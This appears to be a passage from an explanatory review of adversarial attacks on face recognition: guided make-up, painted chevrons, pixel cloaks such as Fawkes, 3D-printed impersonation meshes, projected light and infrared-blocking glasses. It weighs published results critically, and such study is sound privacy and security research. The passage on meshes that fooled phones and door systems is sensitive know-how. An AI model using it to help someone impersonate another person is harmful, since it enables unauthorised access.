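Wei and colleagues note in their survey that the field still lacks standard tests covering different cameras, lighting and thresholds. Until such tests exist, the most informative comparisons are between a computed pattern and a plain one of the same size, on the same faces and in the same study.

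## Can make-up or face paint do what a patch does?

Make-up and face paint have stopped recognisers from matching people, though results vary widely. In a 2021 corridor test, natural-looking make-up cut the share of video frames in which ArcFace recognised people from 48% to 1%. In a 2026 test of bold face paint, five of the ten recognisers tested still matched over 90% of photographs to the right person.

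A printer can reproduce almost any pattern, but make-up has to be simple enough to paint by hand on a curved, moving face. Many researchers avoid this difficulty by using software to edit photographs before people post them online, adding either make-up or changes too faint to notice. These edits don't affect what a street camera records.

### Natural-looking make-up guided by a heat map

Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, wanted a disguise that airport staff wouldn't notice. Staff can ask a traveller to take off a hat or patterned glasses, but they are unlikely to object to ordinary make-up. The method uses a surrogate recogniser, FaceNet, to decide where the make-up should go:

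1. Software makes a heat map of the wearer's photograph, showing where changes would affect the match most.
2. Someone adds make-up to the hottest area with a virtual make-up program.
3. If the surrogate still matches the wearer, the process starts again with the new picture.
4. Once the match fails, a make-up artist copies the look onto the wearer's face.

The heat map comes from a reversed version of FaceNet's triplet loss:

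*L* = max(0, |*f*(*a*) − *f*(*n*)|² − |*f*(*a*) − *f*(*p*)|² + 0.8)

Here *a* is the wearer's photograph, *p* is another photograph of the wearer, and *n* is a photograph of a stranger. The loss falls as the wearer looks less like themselves and more like the stranger. Anna's first photograph had a squared distance of 0.22 from her second and 0.53 from Ben's, which gives a loss of 0.53 − 0.22 + 0.8 = 1.11. If make-up changed the distances to 0.40 and 0.45, the loss would fall to 0.85.

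To keep the looks natural, the researchers used only everyday colours and techniques, such as eye shadow, lipstick, contouring and reshaping the eyebrows. Ten men and ten women aged 20 to 28 each walked down a corridor past two cameras three times, once without make-up, once with random natural-looking make-up and once with the guided make-up. The recogniser was ArcFace, with a threshold of 0.42. The table shows the share of detected faces that ArcFace matched to the right person.

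| | No make-up | Random make-up | Guided make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 42.6% | 31.7% | 0.9% |
| Men | 52.5% | 35.8% | 1.5% |
| All | 47.6% | 33.7% | 1.2% |

Random make-up reduced recognition by about 14 percentage points, and guided make-up reduced it by a further 32. The amount of make-up doesn't explain the difference, because the random looks were slightly more intense on average in the digital pictures. But comparing the two doesn't show which techniques mattered. The guided looks could include reshaped eyebrows, which recognisers rely on heavily, and Guetta and colleagues don't report how often the random looks included them.

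The system raised an alarm only after recognising someone in seven frames. At a rate of 1.2%, that would take about 570 frames on average, or nearly a minute in front of a camera that records ten frames a second.

However, the test made dodging fairly easy. ArcFace recognised people in only about half of the frames even without make-up, so many of their scores must already have been close to the threshold. The experiment also tested only one target recogniser, and each participant needed their own design and a make-up artist. The paper describes the surrogate as FaceNet except in one passage, where it names ArcFace. This is probably a slip, but if it isn't, the attack was not black-box.

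### Eye shadow and lipstick for impersonation

Other researchers have tried to use make-up for impersonation. *Adv-Makeup* (Yin, 2021) describes a program that generates eye shadow and computes it on several recognisers at once, so that it is more likely to work on others too. According to Guetta and colleagues, the researchers tested it physically by sticking an eye-shadow tattoo around a volunteer's eyes. The tattoo is closer to a printed patch than to make-up applied by hand, and Guetta and colleagues consider it too conspicuous.

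In the 2023 study *ImU*, An, Yao and colleagues looked for style changes that make-up could reproduce and that would stay consistent across poses and conditions. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe the method as impersonation with lipstick. The method follows the recogniser's gradients in a white-box attack and uses a genetic algorithm in a black-box attack, as Harvey did to find the Viola-Jones detector's ideal face. It requires photographs of the wearer and the target, and a new look for each wearer.

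### Stripes and chevrons that anyone can paint

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, published in March 2026, Borsukiewicz and colleagues looked for a single pattern that would work on every face and be simple enough for anyone to paint. They searched only stripes and chevrons (V shapes), describing each pattern by its colours, width and angle. This left the search with only a handful of numbers to adjust, and so much less freedom than with a full-colour patch of 60 by 20 pixels, which has 3,600.

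The program lays the pattern over the skin in a photograph and mixes the two:

painted pixel = 0.6 × skin + 0.4 × paint

If the skin has a brightness of 200 and the paint 50, the result is 140, so the face still shows through. The program then adjusts the colours, width and angle to lower the average similarity between the painted faces and reference pictures of the same people. In one version, it could use only colours close to a preset list.

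The researchers ran this search ten times on each of four recognisers, each time from a random starting point, using photographs of 1,680 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The table shows the digital results for the best unconstrained chevrons, as the percentage of photographs that each recogniser still matched to the right person.

| Computed on | Tested on IDiff-Face | Tested on FaceNet | Tested on IResNet50 | Tested on TransFace |
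|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDiff-Face | 50.7 | 9.0 | 82.8 | 85.3 |
| FaceNet | 55.5 | 0.6 | 57.9 | 36.4 |
| IResNet50 | 68.3 | 15.2 | 64.4 | 78.5 |
| TransFace | 42.3 | 2.3 | 53.0 | 46.6 |

The patterns transferred well. On three of the four recognisers, a pattern computed on a different recogniser beat the one computed on the target itself. Some of the searches must therefore have missed the best possible pattern and stopped at one that no small change would improve.

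Random patterns had much less effect. The researchers tried 100 of them on 100 people, and on average the recognisers still matched between 84% and 99.9% of photographs. One pattern reduced FaceNet's match rate to 27%, but none reduced TransFace's below 97%.

Small painting errors should not matter much either. When the researchers slightly varied the colour, width and angle of the computed patterns, accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. The largest change was 4.3 points, for IResNet100.

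### From simulated paint to real paint

A flat overlay doesn't follow the shape of a face, so the researchers next used ChatGPT's image generator to paint the patterns onto 92 photographs of 32 people. As a control, they had it redraw the photographs without a pattern. The recognisers still matched at least 98% of the redrawn versions, so the generator had preserved people's identities well enough for the test.

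Finally, they painted the faces of 20 volunteers from several ethnic groups. Each volunteer posed with a bare face, a random pattern, the best unconstrained chevrons and the best constrained stripes. The researchers photographed them from two distances in five poses, and again with glasses if they normally wore them, taking 1,120 photographs in total. Each pattern took five to ten minutes to paint.

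The table compares the simulated chevrons with the results on real faces, again as percentages matched to the right person.

| Recogniser | Simulated chevrons | Real, no paint | Real, random pattern | Real chevrons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 16.2 | 99.5 | 90.8 | 48.7 |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 3.5 | 98.6 | 90.0 | 55.3 |
| SFace (synthetic training faces) | 4.1 | 98.9 | 90.2 | 68.0 |
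| IDiff-Face (synthetic training faces) | 36.5 | 98.6 | 90.7 | 78.7 |
| IResNet50 | 31.0 | 99.4 | 95.7 | 80.1 |
| TransFace (transformer) | 49.7 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 90.7 |
| SwinFace (transformer) | 48.7 | 99.7 | 98.5 | 94.1 |
| EdgeFace (transformer) | 44.2 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| IResNet100 | 11.7 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| IResNet18 | 16.8 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 97.2 |
| Average | 26.2 | 99.5 | 94.9 | 80.2 |

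On real faces, the chevrons lowered average accuracy by about 19 percentage points and the random pattern by about 5, so most of the effect came from the design. The comparison used only one random pattern, though, and in the digital test random patterns varied widely in their effect on FaceNet.

The simulation greatly exaggerated the effect of the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute this to how similar the pictures of each volunteer were to begin with in the real test, because they were all taken on the same day in good, steady light. The paint moved the scores towards the threshold but often not past it.

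They also argue that the simulation is still useful for ranking patterns and recognisers. It correctly predicted the most effective of the three patterns they painted, but it was a poor guide to the size of the differences. Recognisers matched 69.3% of faces with the simulated stripes, compared with 26.2% for the chevrons. With real paint, the figures were 82.8% and 80.2%. The ranking of recognisers changed too. The simulated chevrons fooled IResNet18 more than most other recognisers, but IResNet18 was the most accurate on real paint.

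Transformers matched 91% to 94% of the faces with real chevrons, while the two FaceNet models matched about half. The researchers conclude that transformers resist such attacks much better than convolutional networks. The simulation supports this, but the real photographs support it only partly, because IResNet18 and IResNet100 are convolutional and did better than all three transformers. Training data might explain some of the difference, since TransFace and the three IResNets were trained on the same large collection and the FaceNets on others. But IResNet50 did much worse than the other three models trained on that collection, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

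The paint seems much weaker than the make-up in the 2021 test, but much of that difference comes from how often each system recognised bare faces. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the guided make-up shifted them by about 2.2 standard deviations, and the chevrons shifted IResNet50's scores by about 1.7. If IResNet50 had recognised only 47.6% of bare faces, as ArcFace did in the corridor, a shift of 1.7 would have cut that to about 4%. This is a rough comparison between different recognisers and cameras, but it suggests the same paint could work much better on poor video than on clear photographs.

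A stricter threshold would also help the wearer. Several volunteers reported that their phones' Face ID wouldn't unlock while they wore a computed pattern, and the researchers suspect a strict threshold was the reason. The researchers didn't measure how often this happened, or whether it also happened with the random pattern.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues present the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive, for example at protests, but acknowledge that covering the face would usually hide someone better. The Luxembourg Army funded the research, and the paper suggests military uses for the restricted-colour patterns.

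### Make-up that exists only in the photograph

Make-up transfer copies the make-up style from one photograph onto the face in another. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting Facial Privacy*, built a version called AMT-GAN that also makes a face recogniser match the result to someone else. A user could post the altered picture, and friends would see the user wearing make-up.

AMT-GAN trains networks against each other, as Sharif and colleagues did to design their second set of glasses. Training for make-up transfer normally checks that the network can remove the make-up and recover the original picture. The changes that fool a recogniser disrupt this check, so Hu and colleagues added another network that removes those changes before the check but leaves the visible make-up.

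The researchers tested each recogniser with pictures made using three others. The table shows how often each recogniser matched photographs from one celebrity collection to the target person. TIP-IM is an earlier method that changes pixels without imitating make-up.

| Method | IRSE50 | IR152 | FaceNet | MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 7.3% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 12.7% |
| Adv-Makeup | 22.0% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 22.0% |
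| TIP-IM | 54.4% | 37.2% | 40.7% | 48.7% |
| AMT-GAN | 77.0% | 35.1% | 16.6% | 50.7% |

AMT-GAN did much better than eye shadow alone. *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2023) attributes Adv-Makeup's weakness to changing only a small area around the eyes. It reports that Adv-Makeup succeeded 11.7% of the time against FaceNet on the same celebrity collection, about eight times the rate in the table, so the success rate depends on the details of the test.

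The row for unaltered photographs is also suspicious. Hu and colleagues used thresholds that should give a false-match rate of 1%, but MobileFace matched 12.7% of these photographs to the target. The targets may have looked like many people in the collection, or the thresholds may have been too low, as Parlayıcı and colleagues later found for whole photographs.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that AMT-GAN works better on pictures of women, because the make-up photographs it was trained on show mostly women. It also needs a reference picture for the make-up. CLIP2Protect (2023) uses a written description instead. It searches the codes from which an image generator produces faces for one that keeps the person recognisable to people but not to software. DiffAM (2024) uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. It removes any make-up from the face, then adds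 a style that fools face recognition software.

More recent methods change more than make-up. *Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines protection with ordinary photo editing. A user describes an edit in words, and the program makes it while also pushing the face's embedding towards another person's. Wang and colleagues developed this because face recognition often still matches an edited picture to the person in it.

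In *Adv-TGD*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) train a small add-on to a diffusion model for each pair of user and target. The add-on changes only the face, concentrating on the areas that most affect recognition. They report an average success rate of 85.9% on the four recognisers in the table above, about six points higher than that of an earlier diffusion method.

These pictures can match both the user and the person being impersonated, so a high impersonation rate doesn't show that they hide the user. Published rates can also be hard to reproduce. When Parlayıcı and colleagues ran DiffAM's released code, impersonation succeeded in 31.6% of cases before they corrected the thresholds, compared with the published 75.8%. They could explain only a small part of the gap. They also found two papers that tested the same method on the same photographs with the same thresholds, but reported results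 that differed by up to 23.7 percentage points on one recogniser.

### Pixel cloaks and disguises in the street

Pixel cloaks such as Fawkes and LowKey change a photograph so slightly that people should hardly notice. They are meant for photographs that a company may copy from the web to build a gallery. If the company later searches that gallery with a picture from a street camera, the cloaked photographs shouldn't match, even though the person is wearing no disguise.

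A disguise succeeds if

cos(*f*(*x* with make-up), *f*(*s*)) < threshold

and a cloak succeeds if

cos(*f*(*x*), *f*(*s* with changes)) < threshold

where *x* is the new picture and *s* is the stored one. Cosine similarity is the same whichever picture has changed, but the practical differences are large.

| | Make-up on a face | Altered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| How precise it is | A person copies it by hand, and the camera then blurs it | Software sets every pixel |
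| Where it can help | In front of any camera, while the person wears it | Only in searches that use the altered files |
| How it can fail | The pose, light or paint differs from the plan | The system also has an unaltered photograph |
| Whether the person can change it later | Yes, before going out again | No, once someone has copied the file |

A recognition system crops, rotates and resizes the face before computing an embedding, which makes exact control over pixels less useful. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined 13 ways of protecting photographs and found only one whose developers had tested it with this alignment step. The other developers mostly tested on whole photographs or loosely cropped faces.

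They then ran the same protected pictures through both kinds of preparation. A standard pixel attack prevented a match to the person's own unaltered picture 54.8% of the time with whole photographs and 24.4% with aligned faces. On three newer recognisers, the rate fell from 40.9% to 1.9%.

For example, suppose a cloak changes a row of pixels by +10, −10, +10 and −10, and the software shrinks the picture by keeping every second pixel. The two pixels it keeps are both changed by +10. If alignment shifts the face by one pixel, the two it keeps are both changed by −10, the opposite of what the attacker computed.

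Make-up transfer is less vulnerable to this because it changes broad areas of colour. Moving the sampling points by half a pixel in the shrunken picture lowered the standard attack's success rate by up to 55.5 percentage points. The same shift lowered AMT-GAN's success rate by only 2.0 points and DiffAM's by 1.2.

Pixel attacks can mostly overcome the problem if the program includes the alignment step when it computes the changes. Including it raised the standard attack's success rate on aligned faces from 24.4% to 74.6%.

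### When a better recogniser arrives

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) raises a more fundamental objection to cloaks. People have to alter a photograph before they post it, but a company that copies it can choose its recogniser years later, and faces change slowly enough that the photograph will still be useful. The cloak therefore has to defeat every recogniser the company might use.

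The test used pictures of 530 celebrities. Each trial cloaked all of one person's online photographs, and a recogniser then tried to identify that person in unaltered pictures. An ordinary recogniser got 55% to 77% of these wrong, depending on the cloak, compared with 8% for people whose photographs weren't cloaked.

The company could respond in two ways. The first was to train against the cloak. Fawkes and LowKey are available to everyone, so the researchers ran them on photographs of half the celebrities and trained the recogniser to give the cloaked and original versions similar embeddings. People who used cloaks were then no harder to identify than anyone else. A separate program could tell cloaked photographs from ordinary ones with over 99% accuracy, so a cloak might draw attention to the person using it.

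The second was to wait for a new recogniser that nobody had trained against cloaks. MagFace, from March 2021, uses a margin loss. CLIP is a general image model that OpenAI released in January 2021, and the researchers adapted it to faces.

| Recogniser | Fawkes, July 2020 | LowKey, January 2021 | Fawkes, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face, FaceNet and ArcFace | failed | worked | worked |
| MagFace | failed | worked | failed |
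| Adapted CLIP | failed | failed | failed |

These results are weaker evidence of a decline over time than they first appear. The original Fawkes worked only on the recogniser it targeted and failed even on older ones. The April 2021 version came out after MagFace and still failed on it. The researchers' better evidence comes from ordinary object recognition, where changes computed on models available in 2015 fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

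Radiya-Dixit and colleagues agree that someone could design a cloak against CLIP, but updating a cloak to defeat a new recogniser can't change photographs that a company has already copied. When half of a person's pictures had the original Fawkes cloak and half had the updated one, a recogniser that the updated version normally defeated was wrong only 6% of the time.

A tool could also give each user a secret, random kind of change, so that a company couldn't learn to undo it by running the public version. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider this an open problem, and it wouldn't stop a company that waits. People could also cooperate to protect one another's photographs, as in *FoggySight* (2020), but that doesn't help anyone whose unaltered pictures are already online. In the experiments, a single uncloaked photograph greatly weakened the protection.

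A recogniser that resists cloaks may be less accurate on ordinary faces, as the adapted CLIP model was, and this might make companies hesitate to adopt it. They can still use it as a backup. In one test, the system ran MagFace first and used the more resistant recogniser only when MagFace's confidence was low. On ordinary photographs, this combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone, and fewer than 2% of them needed the second recogniser.

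Later evidence gives cloaks some support, since it shows that a new recogniser doesn't automatically defeat every one. Parlayıcı and colleagues computed pixel changes on recognisers from 2016 to 2019 and tested the changes on three newer recognisers. With the alignment step included, the standard attack prevented a match 47.3% of the time, and an attack that concentrates its changes on the face did so 83.9% of the time. But the newer recognisers were still convolutional networks built for faces, unlike CLIP. The company also needs only one recogniser that works.

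The objection applies less to make-up on the body, because a street camera's owner has to choose a recogniser before the wearer arrives, and the wearer can change the look if it stops working. The wearer loses this advantage if the owner keeps the footage, because a better recogniser could search it years later, just as it could search a cloaked photograph.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry most about people who might post their pictures only because they trust a cloak. They think even a perfect cloak would come too late for most others, because a company could build its gallery entirely from photographs posted before cloaks existed. They argue instead for laws that restrict face recognition.

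## Do these attacks work on unseen systems and real cameras?

Some attacks work on systems the attacker has never inspected, but success on one recogniser is a poor guide to success on another. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) reports that patches made with a basic method dodged ArcFace in 99% of attempts but never dodged Face++, a commercial service. A real system may also combine many video frames, search a large gallery or have a person check the results, and each of these changes an attack's chance of success.

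### Why an attack transfers, and why it often fails to

Recognisers learn from similar photographs, sometimes the same collection, and they all have to find features that differ between people. Many of them therefore respond to the same parts of a face, so a pattern that disturbs one of those parts can move the embedding in several models. But each network also has its own quirks, and the program that computes a patch uses whatever lowers the surrogate's score, whether or not other models share it.

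Here is an invented patch of three pixels. The middle columns show how much the wearer's similarity to their stored photograph would change if a given pixel were one step brighter. To dodge the surrogate, the program darkens pixels 1 and 3 and brightens pixel 2.

| Recogniser | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.06 |
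| Target A | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.05 |
| Target B | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Target A responds to the pixels much like the surrogate, so the attack transfers. On target B, darkening pixel 1 has the opposite effect and cancels most of the gain. A real patch has thousands of pixels, and if two models responded to them in unrelated ways, their effects would almost entirely cancel out.

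One remedy is to compute the pattern on an ensemble, a group of surrogates, and lower the average similarity:

average over recognisers *j* of cos(*f*ⱼ(*x* ⊕ *p*), *f*ⱼ(*s*))

If the program used all three models above as surrogates, it would gain most from changing pixels 2 and 3, where the models agree. Using an ensemble still doesn't guarantee that the attack will work on a model outside it. AMT-GAN's digital make-up, computed on three recognisers at a time, worked far better on some unseen models than on others.

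Wei and colleagues describe two methods that get some of the benefit with fewer recognisers. DFANet randomly switches off parts of a single surrogate so that the pattern can't depend on any one part. Sibling-Attack adds a network that predicts facial attributes, which makes sense because embeddings also record many attributes.

It's also hard to know which surrogate to choose. Borsukiewicz and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks transferred better from simple models to complex ones. In their own simulations of face paint, though, the two best unrestricted patterns came from TransFace, a transformer and one of the more complex models. When they restricted the colours, the best patterns came from simpler networks.

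Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. In Xiao and colleagues' digital tests, their best patches computed on ArcFace dodged FaceNet 94% of the time, while those computed on FaceNet dodged ArcFace only 36% of the time. FaceNet was also easier to disturb than ArcFace in the forehead-patch experiment, so a high transfer rate may partly reflect a weak target.

### Patterns that have to look like a face

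Xiao and colleagues found two signs that ordinary patches were fitted too closely to ArcFace, the surrogate model used to design them. When they changed only the search's starting image, impersonation on CosFace rose from 37% to 50%, so the original search had been finding patterns too specific to ArcFace. Allowing larger pixel changes improved transfer at first but reduced it beyond about 40 of the 255 brightness levels.

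Their solution, GenAP, restricts the program to pictures an image generator can produce. If the generator has learned from faces, the patch has to look like part of a face, and recognisers tend to respond more similarly to faces than to arbitrary patterns. The researchers tested this by swapping the generator. The table shows how often digital patches shaped like glasses frames, all computed on ArcFace, impersonated someone else.

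| What the generator had learned from | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 26.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Cars | 98.5% | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| Faces | 100% | 58.3% | 46.3% |

Patches from the car generator fooled ArcFace almost every time but the other two models only about one time in ten. This is good evidence that face-like features help a patch transfer. But some of the effect needs no computation, since pasting the target's own features into the same area fooled CosFace 37% of the time and FaceNet 30%.

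The researchers also tried the patches on two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun, using 400 pairs of celebrity photographs for each aim.

| Aim and method | Face++ | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging, ordinary patch | 16.3% | 73.5% |
| Dodging, face-like patch | 79.8% | 99.0% |
| Impersonation, target's features pasted on | 24.3% | 9.0% |
| Impersonation, ordinary patch | 19.0% | 6.5% |
| Impersonation, face-like patch | 34.3% | 17.0% |

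Face-like patches worked better for both dodging and impersonation, but most impersonation attempts still failed. Aliyun was the easier service to dodge and the harder one to fool by impersonation, a pattern that a stricter matching threshold would produce. The dodging tests didn't include plain glasses for comparison, so some of the effect may come from covering the area around the eyes.

The tests above were all digital. In a small physical test, one volunteer wore three pairs of printed glasses, each meant to impersonate a different person. The average similarity to the target was between 0.12 and 0.27 on CosFace and between 0.23 and 0.33 on FaceNet. These scores beat an earlier method's in five of the six comparisons. Even the highest FaceNet average would fall well short of the 0.467 threshold that Parlayıcı and colleagues found for that model.

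An attacker could instead use the scores that a commercial service returns to guide a search, as the Gaussian Patch does with ArcFace's scores. Kaznacheev and colleagues note that such services limit the number of requests. Face++ allows roughly three per second on its basic commercial plans, so a search of 20,000 requests would take almost two hours. A street camera doesn't show scores to the people it films, so an attack on one usually has to rely on transfer.

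### Printed meshes and projected light

The strongest physical results on commercial products come from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*. They 3D-printed coloured pieces that fit over part of the wearer's face, using a surrogate model to design each piece to impersonate one person. Volunteers wore the pieces in tests of 50 attacker-target pairs.

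On three commercial recognition services, the average similarity to the target rose from 22 to 82, from 9 to 84 and from 24 to 75. The services were Amazon, Face++ and Tencent, but the paper doesn't identify which result belongs to which. These averages are on each service's own scale and don't show how many attackers would have passed a given threshold. The pictures also passed four commercial presentation attack detectors, which check that the camera sees a live, undisguised face, in 41 to 48 of 50 cases.

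The researchers then tried two phones and two access control systems, all unnamed. Each device had to match the face and accept it as live.

| Device | Successful impersonations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23 of 50 |
| 2 | 6 of 10 |
| 3 | 7 of 10 |
| 4 | 3 of 10 |

Overall, 39 of 80 attempts succeeded. This is serious for a lock, because an attacker may be able to try more than once. But the samples are small, and seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. The main results also include no worn piece that only copied the target's features, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the computation and how much from wearing a good partial mask. Each piece also required a photograph of the target, a 3D printer and a careful fit to one attacker's face.

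An adversarial pattern can be projected onto the face as light, which leaves nothing on the face itself. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) tested this with a webcam and a projector on 50 people, using two open-source recognisers and one commercial system. It found that the light could be used for both dodging and impersonation, in white-box and black-box attacks. *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System* (2025) adjusted the patterns to the resolution and colours of the equipment. With these adjustments, similarity scores in front of a camera were on average only 14% lower than in the digital version of the attack.

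In *ProjAttacker*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) also simulated how skin reflects the light and how a camera processes the picture. Earlier patches lost much of their effect once a real camera had blurred, recoloured and compressed them. Wei and colleagues credit this kind of modelling, which Yang and colleagues' meshes also use, with solving this problem.

The projected light has to land in the right place on the face. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) report in *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* that placement errors were negligible in 50 physical tests. They suggest access control, phone unlocking and attendance machines as settings for the attack. In all three, a person stands still close to the camera. Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that projection needs dedicated equipment and controlled lighting, so it would be little use to someone walking down a street.

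### Ten frames instead of one

A camera usually films a passer-by many times. Suppose a system misses the wearer in each frame with probability 0.634, the lowest rate for the forehead patch on ArcFace. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing all ten would be

0.634¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

so a system that needs only one good frame would recognise the wearer 99% of the time.

Neighbouring frames aren't independent, because they share the same light and nearly the same pose. If all ten were identical, the system would miss all of them 63.4% of the time. The real chance lies between that figure and the one for independent frames. For example, if the system misses 95% of frames on the half of occasions when conditions suit the patch, and 31.8% on the other half, the average is still 63.4%, but the chance of missing all ten is about 30%.

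To avoid false matches, some systems require more than one good frame before they raise an alert. The table compares two rules for the same patch.

| Frames needed for an alert | Alert if frames are independent | Alert if good frames cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 99% | 70% |
| 7 of 10 | 3% | 30% |

If the frames in which a system recognises someone come in clusters, the wearer is less likely to be identified when one such frame is enough, but more likely when the system needs seven out of ten. Zolfi and colleagues' corridor test required seven. The system recognised people in masks printed with a stranger's lower face in only about 30% of frames, yet it still identified most of them. If frames were independent, a run of ten would contain seven recognised frames only about 1% of the time. Each walk contained many runs of ten, which gave the system more chances, but the likelier explanation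 is that recognised frames came in clusters, for example when someone looked straight at the camera.

A success rate per frame therefore isn't enough to predict whether a camera will identify someone, which also depends on how many frames the camera captures, how similar they are and how many have to match.

### Galleries, thresholds and human checks

Other choices by the system's owner can help one kind of attack and hinder the other.

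| Change to the system | Dodging | Impersonating one person |
|---|---|---|
| Larger gallery, only the top match counts | easier | harder |
| Stricter threshold | easier | harder |
| More stored pictures of each person | harder | easier |
| A person checks a list of candidates | usually harder | harder |

In a larger gallery, more strangers can outscore the wearer. Suppose a patch lowers the wearer's score so far that any one stranger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of beating it. In a gallery of 1,000 people, the chance that at least one does is 1%. With 100,000 people it is 63%, and with a million it is nearly certain. So if a test counts a success whenever a stranger ranks first, the same patch will have a higher success rate in a larger gallery.

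Owners of large galleries also have reason to set strict thresholds. To expect only one false match among 19 million photographs, an owner would need a false match rate of one in 19 million, far stricter than a phone's. More genuine matches would then fall below the threshold. Borsukiewicz and colleagues think their face paint might therefore work better in a gallery of billions, though they didn't test this. The painted volunteers whose phones wouldn't unlock are weak evidence that strict thresholds make the paint more effective.

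Storing several pictures of each person works against a dodger, even if the system compares new faces only with the average of the stored embeddings. If a person's *k* stored embeddings have a similarity of *r* to one another, and a new picture has a similarity of *c* to each, then its similarity to their average is

*kc* / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*)

If ten stored pictures have *r* = 0.5 and a disguise lowers *c* to 0.25, then at a threshold of 0.3 the wearer matches none of the pictures but does match their average, with a similarity of 0.34. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each picture and keeps what they have in common. A stranger's similarity rises far less, from 0.08 to 0.11. An impersonator can benefit from the same effect, since a look that slightly resembles every picture of the target may match the average.

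Losing first place to a stranger is not enough to hide the wearer when a person checks the results. In the gallery of a million, about ten strangers would outscore the wearer, so a list of the top 50 candidates would almost certainly still include the right photograph. The reviewer might then recognise the face despite a forehead patch. Reviewers also make mistakes, as the volunteers did when a change of hairstyle led them to reject genuine photographs.

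A human reviewer is a bigger obstacle to impersonation. The computed pattern changes the embedding but doesn't make the attacker look like the target to a person, and patterned glasses attract attention. Phones and unattended doors have no reviewer, which is one reason the results for 3D-printed pieces matter most there.

### Clothes that hide a body from a detector

Most of the patterned clothing on sale targets person detectors or object detectors, not face recognition. Person detectors find human bodies in an image, and object detectors also look for things such as cars and bags. A person detector can miss someone whose face is in plain view. This would prevent recognition if the system looks for faces only inside the bodies it has found, but it makes little difference if the system scans the whole picture for faces.

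A reviewer for Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* walked past an ordinary security camera, first in normal clothes and then in each product. Four products from Yelo Pomelo and all the garments from AntiAI Clothing kept the camera from detecting the reviewer as a person. The comparison with normal clothes makes this test more useful than a seller's demonstration, but it covered only one camera and didn't test face recognition. Cap_able, an Italian brand, tests its clothes against YOLO, a widely used object detector. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* quotes Digital Trends' warning that such a test can't prove a garment will defeat face recognition in public.

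Some cameras can flag people who are lying down, loitering or fighting without identifying them, so the relevant target for an attack is the person detector. 404 Media's *This Digital Camouflage Shirt Confuses AI Powered Surveillance Cameras* describes a shirt made in response to police cameras of this type at a Berlin underground station.

The most publicised product of 2026 is noRecognition, a set of computed patterns by the security specialist Bill Swearingen. He presented it in August at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. For its first public test, he and the video channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, a surveillance company. According to TechSpot, Swearingen told TechCrunch that the test proved the pattern works. The camera still records everything, and the pattern is meant only to keep the software from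 recognising what is in the picture. Because the test used a car, it is not evidence that a patterned shirt would stop a recogniser from matching the wearer's face.

Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he has beaten every model he has tested, but that a pattern that beats one often fails on several others. He was still looking for one that works on many models at once, though his crowdfunding campaign had already raised more than $40,000 against a goal of $5,000.

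### Glasses that block infrared light

Infrared-blocking glasses affect some face recognition systems. Apple's Face ID, for example, shines infrared light on the face and records the reflection with an infrared camera. Lenses that reflect or absorb this light hide the eyes from that camera, but the eyes stay visible to people and ordinary cameras.

The online shop Zenni launched a coating of this kind, ID Guard, in July 2025. A reporter who tested the lenses for 404 Media's *Zenni’s Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age* could not unlock an iPhone with Face ID while wearing them. The lenses also blacked out the eyes in infrared photographs. But 404 Media warns that a daylight photo of the wearer, taken with a normal camera, would still have a good chance of matching one in a database. The title of an article based on that test, *Zenni Blocks Facial Recognition with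 Rose Colored Glasses* (Doud, 2025), therefore overstates the protection.

The Mozilla Foundation's reviewer had a similar experience with Reflectacles glasses. They stopped an iPhone and a colleague's Windows computer from recognising the wearer, but the security camera still detected a person. The brand's basic infrared-blocking glasses cost $208, according to BGR's *Steer Clear Of Public Facial Recognition With This Simple Glasses Upgrade*.

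A phone's failure to unlock is limited evidence that the glasses defeat face recognition, because a phone has a strict threshold and can always ask for a passcode. Security cameras that use infrared light at night are a harder test. The blacked-out lenses would look much like sunglasses to these cameras, and sunglasses rarely changed the top match in clear photographs, though they did so more often in blurred ones. Neither 404 Media nor the Mozilla Foundation reports using such pictures to search a gallery.

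404 Media's *The State of Anti-Surveillance Design* suggests that the most effective gear may be ordinary clothing people already own. This is plausible for clothing that covers much of the face, but the best recognisers in NIST's 2020 tests still matched most people in large masks.

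## How can a recognition system resist these attacks?

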